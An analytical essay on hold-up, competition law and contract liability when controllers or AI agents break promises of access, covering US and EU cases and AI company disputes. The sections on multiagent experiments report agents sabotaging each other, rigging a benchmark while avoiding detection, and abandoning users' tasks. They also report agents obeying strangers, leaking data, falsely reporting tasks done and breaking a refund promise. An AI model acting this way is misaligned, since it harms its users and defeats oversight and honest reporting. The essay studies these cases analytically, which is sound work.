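In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a federal statute already required it to share the network with rivals. A customer of one rival complained that Verizon was filling the rivals' orders late and badly to drive their customers away. A could renege in a similar way, by keeping the gateway open but serving B slowly.

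The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It distinguished *Aspen Skiing* because Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals and hadn't given up any profit by serving them badly. It also said the earlier case lay "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. As Taladay's article stresses, the Court wrote that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. It doubted the "virtue of forced sharing" because sharing might weaken the incentive of the monopolist, the rival or both to invest.

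Hovenkamp finds that most federal appeals courts responded by demanding proof that plaintiffs can hardly ever supply. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), for example, Microsoft had given outside developers early access to a feature of the system's file browser while it was preparing Windows 95, and then withdrew it. Novell, which owned the WordPerfect word processor, said that the withdrawal had delayed its product. The appeals court ruled for Microsoft. Novell had to show not only that Microsoft had ended a voluntary arrangement, but also that it had sacrificed short-term profit to harm competition, and Microsoft expected to gain by selling more of its own office software.

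That requirement fits hold-up badly because it covers a controller that loses money by breaking its word, and in hold-up the controller usually profits. Here A gains 11 at once and sacrifices nothing. A's conduct would look more like Aspen Skiing's if it instead cut B off, served nobody in its place and lost the fee of 10.

Some claims still get past the first stage. vLex's *Unilateral Refusal-To-Deal Claims*, an article for lawyers, reports that the federal appeals court in New York recently suggested that prior dealings may be the key allegation in deciding whether a case can proceed. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit likewise revived a claim against the cable company Comcast, which had ended years of voluntary cooperation with a rival seller of television advertising.

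### The European tests

European Union law forbids a firm to abuse a dominant position. The leading case on refused access, *Bronner* (1998), began when the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper asked to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a dominant firm abuses its position by refusing a service only if three conditions hold:

- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked
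- the controller has no objective justification for refusing
- the service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could distribute its newspaper by post and through shops, so its rival's delivery network wasn't indispensable, even though Bronner was too small to afford its own. B's claim would probably fail for a similar reason if any other gateway offered usable data.

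The court has since limited the cases to which the demanding *Bronner* conditions apply. In January 2023 it ruled against Lithuania's state railway, which had torn up track that a competitor could have used. The court held that destroying a facility was a different act from refusing to share one, so the conditions didn't protect the railway. Taladay cites the ruling as a sign that the essential facilities doctrine is shrinking, but applying the conditions to fewer cases makes it easier to hold dominant firms liable in the rest.

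Neither of the next two rulings favored Google. *Google Shopping* (2024) concerned search results that displayed Google's own price-comparison service prominently and pushed competing services down the page. According to the law firm Linklaters, the court held that the *Bronner* conditions didn't apply because Google had granted access on discriminatory terms rather than refusing it. Correcting those terms interferes less with a firm's freedom of contract than forcing it to grant access.

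*Android Auto* concerned Google's outright refusal to make Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen, work with an Italian energy company's app for finding and paying for electric-vehicle charging. The court held in February 2025 that when a dominant firm built its platform for others to use as well as itself, access doesn't have to be indispensable. It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. Google could justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what the app needed within a reasonable time, and could ask for an appropriate payment.

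The court's adviser, Advocate General Laila Medina, had recommended a similar approach. She reasoned that an open platform gains from each additional app, so a duty to admit apps doesn't weaken its incentive to invest. Linklaters objected that platforms are open to different degrees, that more apps don't always make a better platform, and that a duty to build an interface for a fee looks much like a contract. The last objection has some force, because the controller ends up bound by terms it never agreed to, but it is weaker when the controller had agreed to terms and then withdrew.

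### Four ways to renege, under two legal systems

The next table assumes that A's principal is dominant and sells a product that competes with B's. Without those assumptions, B has almost no case under either system.

| What A does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels B's key | Usually lawful, unless A gave up profit to harm a rival, as in *Aspen Skiing* | Can be an abuse, under the looser *Android Auto* test if A built the gateway for outsiders |
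| Raises the fee from 10 to 21 | Usually lawful, unless the fee amounts to a refusal | Can be an abuse if the price is unfair or A's own product pays less |
| Slows B's requests | *Trinko* rejected a claim of this kind | Can be an abuse if A serves its own product faster |
| Puts its own product first | No separate rule, so the refusal standard applies | Can be an abuse, as in *Google Shopping* |

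The table does not include the promise of 10. Competition law protects competition, so it mostly does not cover a controller that squeezes a customer without weakening any competitor, even if the controller clearly broke its promise. Whether A's principal owes B money for the broken promise is a matter of contract. Competition law can help B when the contract does not address the problem, for instance when A promised access but not equal speed.

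Another obstacle is that B needs a quick result. MCI and the towns in Otter Tail waited years, while B's customers may leave within a week. Farella Braun + Martel note that some American courts have temporarily ordered platforms not to cut off access while a case is pending. Such an order would often help B more than winning later.

### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Guggenberger wants American courts to revive the essential facilities doctrine for online platforms that act as gatekeepers. He notes that Democrats and Republicans in a congressional inquiry into digital markets each endorsed rights of access in 2020. One of the main arguments he disputes is that a monopolist has no reason to exclude a firm that depends on it, since the monopolist can take the whole profit through its fee.

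Suppose there is room for only one product based on A's data. B's product would earn 22, and one from A's own principal would earn 18. If A can charge any fee, it does best to keep B and charge it almost 22 once B has adapted. But if A must honour its promise to charge 10, it earns 8 more by shutting B out and selling its own product. A controller that keeps to a low fee therefore has more reason to favour itself in other ways. Guggenberger objects that courts and scholars have treated the economic argument as a rule, although it holds only under special conditions.

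In *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer* (2023), the law professor Thomas Nachbar argues that the essential facilities doctrine has courts ask the wrong question. In his view, a monopoly case needs both market power and anticompetitive conduct, but under the doctrine courts ask whether the facility is essential and whether the owner refused access, not why the owner refused. A court that examines the reasons doesn't need the doctrine, because an anticompetitive refusal by a monopolist is already unlawful. Nachbar would treat access as a remedy that courts can order after finding a violation on other grounds.

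Nachbar also doubts that judges can supervise access. When the federal communications regulator made AT&T open its network to new kinds of services, it took years of proceedings to define and manage the connection points. He argues that such duties work only when the need for access and the form it takes are fairly stable, which isn't true of internet platforms. Gateways have the same problem, since every change of format or rate limit could start a new dispute. The legal scholar Phillip Areeda, whose 1989 article remains the best-known criticism of the doctrine, would have limited it to cases where a regulator could oversee access. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court later treated the presence of a regulator as a reason for courts to stay out, so very few cases would satisfy both positions.

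Taladay objects partly on property grounds, asking why a firm that paid none of the cost should get to use what another firm built. He observes that many of the successful claims involved railways, ports, power lines and telephone networks that relied on public money or public land. He also warns that reformers would replace "essential" with a weaker test. If "insufficient alternatives" were enough, he writes, an online shop that stocked 52 brands of heavy-duty stapler would face a claim from a fifty-third brand.

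Hovenkamp blames the confusion on applying a single standard to two kinds of refusal. His example is a firm that owns the only satellites supplying internet access to rural areas. In what he calls a primary refusal, rival internet providers want to use the satellites to compete for the firm's own subscribers. Forcing the firm to share them would take away the reward for launching them, so he would leave such refusals alone unless patent law, regulation or another body of law requires access. In a secondary refusal, the firm also sells internet telephony and blocks competing telephone services from its network. Prohibiting the blocking leaves the satellite monopoly intact and prevents the firm from extending it to another market.

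He would judge secondary refusals by the same standard as tying, in which a firm sells one product only to customers who also take another. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal shut rivals out of an appreciable part of the second market, but not that the controller had sacrificed profit.

For the gateway, Hovenkamp's distinction is the most useful of these proposals. If B sells an analysis product that competes with one from A's principal, B's claim is secondary, and the test examines the harm B complains of. If B wants to resell A's data through its own gateway, the claim is primary and B would lose. His proposal doesn't help an access seeker that doesn't compete with the facility's controller. It also doesn't solve Nachbar's problem of supervision. Hovenkamp concedes that this problem is greater than in ordinary tying cases but thinks courts can usually manage it.

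### Does forced sharing weaken the incentive to build?

The concern in *Trinko* about investment is a hold-up argument, with the controller as the victim. Suppose the gateway costs 60 to build and serves ten customers like B, each paying 10. The builder receives 100 and gains 40. If a court later cuts the fee to 5, the builder receives 50 and loses 10. Closing the gateway wouldn't recover the 60, so the builder keeps serving customers even though the project as a whole loses money. A firm that expected such a ruling wouldn't build the gateway.

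Customers face the same danger from the other side, and none of them adapts if they expect a fee of 21. The ten customers and the builder then miss out on a combined surplus of 80, which is ten times 14 minus the cost of building. In this example, both sides invest if they can rely on any fee between 6 and 14. A duty to share at a fee in that range does not discourage investment and can make it possible, while a fee outside the range stops one side or the other from investing.

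Courts are poorly placed to find the workable range of access fees. If only half of all gateways attract customers, a builder must charge 12 at each successful one to break even, yet a judge who looks at the costs of one successful gateway would conclude that 6 was enough. Investors in risky projects therefore have good reason to fear a price that a court sets afterwards. Low access fees also reduce rivals' incentive to build an alternative. Elbow Lake, for example, built its generating plant because Otter Tail had refused to supply it.

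The objection is much weaker when the controller has already set its own fee. A presumably chose 10 because it expected to profit at that level, so holding A to that fee takes away nothing it expected when it made the offer. The court also doesn't have to work out a fair fee, because it can enforce the agreed one. *Aspen Skiing* and *Android Auto* partly follow this logic, because in both cases the controller had voluntarily opened its facility before refusing access.

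But a rule that punishes controllers for ending cooperation also gives them a reason not to begin it, or to begin only on terms that let them leave. Farella Braun + Martel report that contracts for access to software interfaces usually let the platform end access without giving a reason. Such a clause weakens any complaint that the platform broke its promise, but it also warns an access seeker that reads it before spending anything on adaptation.

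## Reported access disputes involving AI companies and AI agents

OpenAI used an exit clause in August 2026 when it announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool. The table lists that case and four others in which one company controlled something that an AI company or its customers needed.

| Controller | Access seeker | What the access seeker relied on | What changed | Latest position |
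|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cursor | OpenAI's models | OpenAI gave notice in August 2026 | New agreement in December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Windsurf, another coding tool | Direct access to Claude models | Anthropic withdrew most of it in June 2025 | Access returned in July 2025 under a new owner |
| Meta | Rival AI assistants | Free use of WhatsApp's business interface | A ban from January 2026, then a fee from March | EU order of June 2026 to restore free access |
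| Amazon | Perplexity's browser agent | Its users' own Amazon accounts | Amazon refused permission and sued in November 2025 | An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but the lawsuit continued |
| Nvidia, once it owns Hugging Face | Developers who share AI models there | Nvidia's promise to keep the site open | Nothing yet | Purchase due to close in the first half of 2027 |

People made the decisions in all five cases, so the cases are evidence about principals rather than agents. The cases became public because somebody complained, sued or published a notice. Customers that quietly accept a worse deal and controllers that keep their word leave no such record, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often promises of access fail.

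### OpenAI, Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. Until then, Cursor would get no new models, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

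OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing, so Cursor suffered for its new owner's record. But SpaceX also competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI could have made the same announcement to weaken it.

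OpenAI used a right that Cursor had agreed to, so by OpenAI's account it broke no promise. But Cursor had expected more than the contract gave it. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, quoted by tbreak, said the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business".

Cursor was in a much better position than B. It offered models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, and in July it had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. The Next Web (2026) therefore judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

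On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

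OpenAI may have been worried about misuse and found a way to address it, or it may have used the threat of a cutoff to get better terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI didn't explain its reversal and that the new safeguards remain vague. As in the Fisher Body dispute, the events fit both an honest concern and a hold-up, and the contract that might help distinguish them is secret.

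Anthropic gave much less warning in June 2025, when it withdrew access from Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf had wanted to pay for it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July 2025 and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again.

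In both cases a rival had acquired the customer or was expected to, and the customer's own conduct hardly mattered. An access seeker can ask for a long notice period, but this protects it less than it appears to. Suppose B's gain of 12 from access, after the fee, arrives evenly over a year. B would need eight months to recover the 8 it spent. A notice period of 76 days guarantees it only about 2.5 of that 8, and five days guarantees almost nothing.

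### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta reneged in two of the four ways, first by refusing access and then by raising the price. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. Until October 2025, the API's terms did not restrict general-purpose AI assistants, which used it for free. By OpenAI's count, 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*).

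On 15 October 2025, Meta announced a ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. The ban took effect three months later and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would remove their chatbots. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December, and in March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) preliminarily finds that the fee is equivalent in practice to the ban.

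On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days. Meta must keep them until the investigation ends. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, gives June 2029 as the latest end date for this requirement in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission may fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

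The European Commission objected to Meta withdrawing WhatsApp access that it had already given to competing AI assistants. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that EU law judges such a withdrawal more strictly than refusing access in the first place. The Commission didn't argue that Meta had promised to keep the interface open. The assistants' makers had relied on Meta's existing practice and on terms that Meta could rewrite.

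The Commission avoided calculating a fair fee by returning to the old terms. Ribera said that Meta only had to go back to what it had done voluntarily until January. But the old fee was zero, which makes the remedy more debatable than holding A to a fee of 10. Meta may have offered free access without expecting chatbots to use it on this scale. Kirkwood notes that Meta designed the product for customer service. *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that "some of the largest companies in the world" would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European firms that pay for it.

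Meta also argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored real access. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision. The first is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's 50 million users on WhatsApp, although they could presumably have used its app or website instead. Meta said it would appeal.

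The Commission acted quickly by its own standards. Kirkwood cites a study done for the Commission, which found that such investigations last almost four years on average, and Ribera said the Commission had last used its emergency power in 2019. Even so, the ban and then the fee kept rivals out for nearly five months before the order. An order that took that long would come too late for B, though it might still help B's competitors or deter the next controller.

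### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon, which controls access to its site, accuses Perplexity, an AI search company seeking access, of reneging. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. Users who are signed in to their Amazon accounts can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. According to the appeals court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

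Amazon claims that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says Perplexity then broke the agreement and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that, before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

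Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its users had allowed.

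The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated the injunction on 4 August. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* summarises the court's reasoning that Perplexity probably doesn't break the anti-hacking laws, because the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of those laws. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents. The lawsuit continued, and Amazon said it was considering its next steps.

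The appeal court ruled on who accesses Amazon's computers, not on whether Perplexity broke an agreement, so the 2024 pause remains Amazon's claim. If Amazon could prove it, the case would be a rare example of a party that controls a resource relying on a promise from one seeking access.

The Ninth Circuit found that the Assistant probably isn't an intruder, which removed one legal means of enforcing the platform veto that Zhang and Xu modelled. The finding doesn't require Amazon to serve the Assistant, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it.

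Amazon can block the Assistant if it identifies itself, but if it doesn't, Amazon can't keep a record of its behavior, and the repeated dealing that might make an agent's promises credible can't begin. Perplexity would have no reason to send an identifying label without some assurance that Amazon wouldn't use it to exclude the agent. Zhang and Xu's certification scheme could provide that assurance.

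### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

On 2 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) gives the price as about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion to retain staff. More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the site, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), and it holds over three million models.

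Many of those companies run the models on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's technology. StorageReview's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B* describes this as a pledge to keep the platform hardware-neutral.

A public promise like this means little unless Nvidia has some other reason to keep it. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue pointed out that the site's software is open source, so anyone unhappy with the new owner can copy it and run it elsewhere. SiliconANGLE argues that this option is "stronger than any promise", because Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for trust and reach that it would lose by favouring its own products.

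The argument works for outright refusal. If Nvidia closed the site to users of rival chips, they would have a strong reason to leave together, and the software would be available to them. The argument is weaker for less visible ways to renege. Copying the software wouldn't bring over the site's 18 million users, and none of them would move because search results had begun to favour models tuned for Nvidia's chips. Huang's promise to stay open barely covers rankings, download speeds or how soon new features support a competitor's hardware. Axios also notes that the purchase will show Nvidia which models and datasets are becoming popular. Nvidia would gain that advantage without breaking any promise, and it would be hard for rivals to match.

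Nvidia has not yet had an opportunity to break its promise of neutrality because the purchase is not complete. It expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. The promise will be tested when a rival's chip becomes a serious alternative and neutrality starts to reduce Nvidia's sales.

### Agents that fought over one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents controlled each other's access. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine that ran a program, and each had to rewrite that program in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

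Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Every agent could act as the controller. One running on Mythos Preview reasoned that it could revoke the other two users' administrator rights, called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed doing so against an endless conflict.

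Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict continued until time ran out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or ran out of time, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, an agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

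In many truces, the agents sensibly apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they instead agreed to a contest to measure how fast the program ran in each language, with the winner taking over the codebase. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. When it won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

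The agents kept their bargain with each other, and two users lost out as a result. In Singh's terms, each agent owed its user a finished rewrite, and only the user could release it from that obligation, but the losing agents released themselves. These agents kept a commitment that their principals had not authorised, whereas people designing commitments between agents usually worry that the agents will break them. If A and B's agents settled a dispute over the gateway this way, B's principal might discover that its own agent had conceded data the principal needed.

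The experiment provides limited evidence about reneging. Anthropic tested only its own models, used the same model for all three agents, and gave them conflicting instructions. No agent had promised the others anything before the conflict started, so the lockouts were not broken promises. The contests occurred in several runs, but Anthropic does not say how many.

Two of Anthropic's other experiments are relevant to how well a second gateway protects B. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of one model settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. If several gateways run on the same model, a rival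 gateway may therefore charge as much as A does, or break its commitments in the same month as A.

### Agents on live systems and in simulated shops

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents on live systems, with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them fail. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information to them. The researchers also recorded agents using shared computing resources without limit and reporting tasks as done when the system showed otherwise.

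Obeying strangers differs from reneging, but it can have the same effect on an access seeker. An agent that takes orders from non-owners might cancel B's key because one of B's competitors asked it to. The models in Wei and colleagues' scripted chats similarly dropped promises when the wrong person called them off. A false report of success can also harm B, which may spend its 8 after A says that access is ready. The researchers were trying to provoke failures, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

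Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run vending businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund in a simulation, then decided to save the money and never paid. In a version with several competing agents, Opus sold chocolate bars to a rival that had run out of stock at markups of more than 70%. The sale broke no promise, since Opus had never agreed to supply the rival at a lower price, but it resembles the last step of a hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's dependence to get better terms. The prompt told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, so the report is weak evidence of how agents with gentler instructions would behave.

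All the agents in these reports were in tests, and none of the reports documents an agent choosing to break a promise of access during ordinary work. The nearest thing is Anthropic's remark that behaviour it had observed in real deployments inspired the codebase experiment. Anthropic doesn't describe that behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether those agents broke a promise or just got in each other's way.

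## Who answers when an AI agent breaks a commitment

If A raises the fee from 10 to 21 after B has adapted, B can't take A to court. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems, unlike corporations, are not currently legal persons, so A's promise to charge 10 binds either A's principal or nobody. Most of the rules on who is bound date from the early years of online shops and automatic ordering systems. They suit a dispute like B's fairly well if B can find A's principal and the principal can pay.

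### How software binds the person behind it

In the United States, the central rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for the states. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, software agents can form a contract between their principals "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The intention that contract law requires comes from the people who programmed and used the software.

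Section 14 leaves the meaning of the terms and the remedy for a breach to ordinary contract law. The Act often lets someone withdraw an order they mistyped on a website if they had no chance to correct it. But if software makes the mistake, its principal usually has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it, but by July 2024 more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce.

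Under the Model Law, the parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated message is. Without such an agreement, the message counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide attributes the act to the person with the strongest link to it, considering who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. In the gateway example, all three factors point to A's principal, even if one company supplied the language model and another runs the servers.

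UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and it avoided the word "decision" for what they do. A party can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule by pointing out that a machine did it, and UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law applies the same principle to contracts that aren't performed. However, the Model Law only establishes whose promise it was, and the penalty for breaking it depends on each country's contract law.

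### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduction six days after booking the first. Air Canada refused because a page the chatbot had linked to ruled out claims after travel.

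Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of $812.02.

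The ruling is a weaker precedent for B than it first appears. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless and misleading statement that the customer reasonably relied on. The damages put the customer where they would have been without the statement. Without it, B would not have adapted, so it would recover the 8 it spent, not the 12 it could claim for a broken contract. If it could recover only 8, B would still pay a fee of almost 14.

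### Suing over the gateway

B's principal would have to prove that A promised a fee of 10 and that the defendant was using A to run the gateway. American law accepts any reasonable proof of the link, such as evidence that the messages could only have come through the defendant's site. B's principal would then show that B was ready to pay and that A demanded 21. The claim would be for the loss of 12 if B refused, or for the extra 11 if B paid.

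B itself could weaken this claim, because the Model Law also covers automated messages that modify or end a contract. If B accepts the fee of 21 to keep the data flowing, A's principal can argue that the parties changed the contract. B's principal couldn't answer merely that no human saw the message. It would have to argue that A forced the change with a threat, which courts accept only in some circumstances. B's instructions should therefore let it pay a disputed fee only under protest.

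On another point, the law protects B better than Singh's formal rules do. Those rules let A cancel without a violation if B has spent its 8 but hasn't yet paid. American courts can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if the parties never completed a contract.

A's intentions matter mainly if B's principal alleges fraud, meaning that A made a promise it never meant to keep. In the repeated games by Shi and colleagues, some agents' private plans already contained the breach when they made the promise. But a court would have to find that A's principal had that intention, and the principal may never have seen the plan. UNCITRAL's drafters considered guidance under which a principal's state of mind could be inferred from how it designed and used the system, but they left the matter to judges. Under that guidance, a principal that told A to promise whatever attracts customers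 would be in a weaker position than one whose agent made false promises unprompted.

Even a dependable court may not deter A from breaking its promise. If B pays 21 and later recovers 11, A's principal keeps 10, which is what it would have earned by keeping the promise. If there is any chance that B won't sue or will lose, breaking the promise is more profitable on average, unless legal costs or lost customers outweigh the gain.

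### Six obstacles to the claim

B may not know who A's principal is. On the open internet, an agent can offer access without naming its principal, and some agents have no accountable principal at all. Punishing the agent itself would achieve little, because developers typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it (Ye and Tan, 2026, *Agent Contracts*).

Even if B can identify the principal behind the agent that broke the commitment, that principal may be insolvent. B's principal can then win a judgment, but it must claim alongside the other creditors and won't recover most of what B lost.

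A may also have exceeded its authority, for example by promising a fee of 10 when its principal had set a minimum of 12. The ordinary law of agency binds a principal to promises it authorised or gave the other side reason to think it had authorised. Putting A in charge of quoting fees probably gives B such a reason. Under an optional article of the Model Law, B can't rely on A's act if A's principal could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. B has no reason to suspect a fee of 10, so the promise stands, but an offer of a year's access for one cent should make B suspicious. The two principals could avoid the argument by agreeing in advance that any message signed with a particular digital key is binding.

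If the principal isn't bound, a human agent who promised without authority is often personally liable for the loss. An AI agent has no money to pay, so B gets nothing.

Sub-agents complicate the claim further. Suppose A's principal hires a contractor to run the gateway, and the contractor's agent delegates pricing to a third company's agent, which raises the fee. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law already has rules on when an agent may delegate its duties and how much discretion a sub-agent has. If the contract names A's principal, B can sue that principal, which can then try to recover the money from the other two companies. If the contract names nobody, B has to work out which of the three companies had the strongest link to the promise, using logs it doesn't hold.

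Even within one organisation, a principal can lose track of what its agents spend. Ye and Tan describe a team that deployed four agents in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan propose that no agent should be able to delegate a larger budget than its own. Applying the same limit to promises would cap what a principal could owe because of a sub-agent, though B would need to know the cap.

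Small losses rarely reach a court. Moffatt paid $125 in tribunal fees, had no lawyer and won, but the decision came 15 months after the first request for a refund. If B's figures were in dollars rather than thousands of dollars, the same fee would be ten times its loss. A controller that overcharges thousands of customers by $11 each could keep nearly all of the money.

A's principal may also be abroad. Kolt and colleagues discuss which country's law an AI system should follow, and their candidates include the countries where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer or user is based. They add that it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. A dispute over the gateway would raise similar questions. The contract can name a law and a court in advance, but a judgment is of little use to B unless the country where the principal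 keeps its money will enforce it.

### Repairing the claim against the principal

Several proposals are meant to remove these obstacles. Strict liability would make principals pay for what their agents do, even if nobody proves the principals were careless. Other proposals would require principals to insure or register their agents, or to put the agent's business into a separate company. A more radical proposal would make the agent a legal person. The table shows how much each proposal would help B.

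| Obstacle | Strict liability | Compulsory insurance | Registration | Separate company | Agent as legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown principal | No | If agents must show their policy | Yes | Yes, if the company is on a public register | If the agent keeps one identity |
| Insolvent principal | No | Yes | No | Up to the company's assets | Up to the agent's assets |
| Exceeded authority | Yes | If the policy covers it | If the register lists the agent's limits | No | Yes, the agent owes what it promised |
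| Sub-agents | If the law names one liable party | If one policy covers the chain | Makes the chain easier to trace | If the company makes every promise | Adds defendants |
| Small loss | No | Yes, if claiming is cheap | No | No | No |
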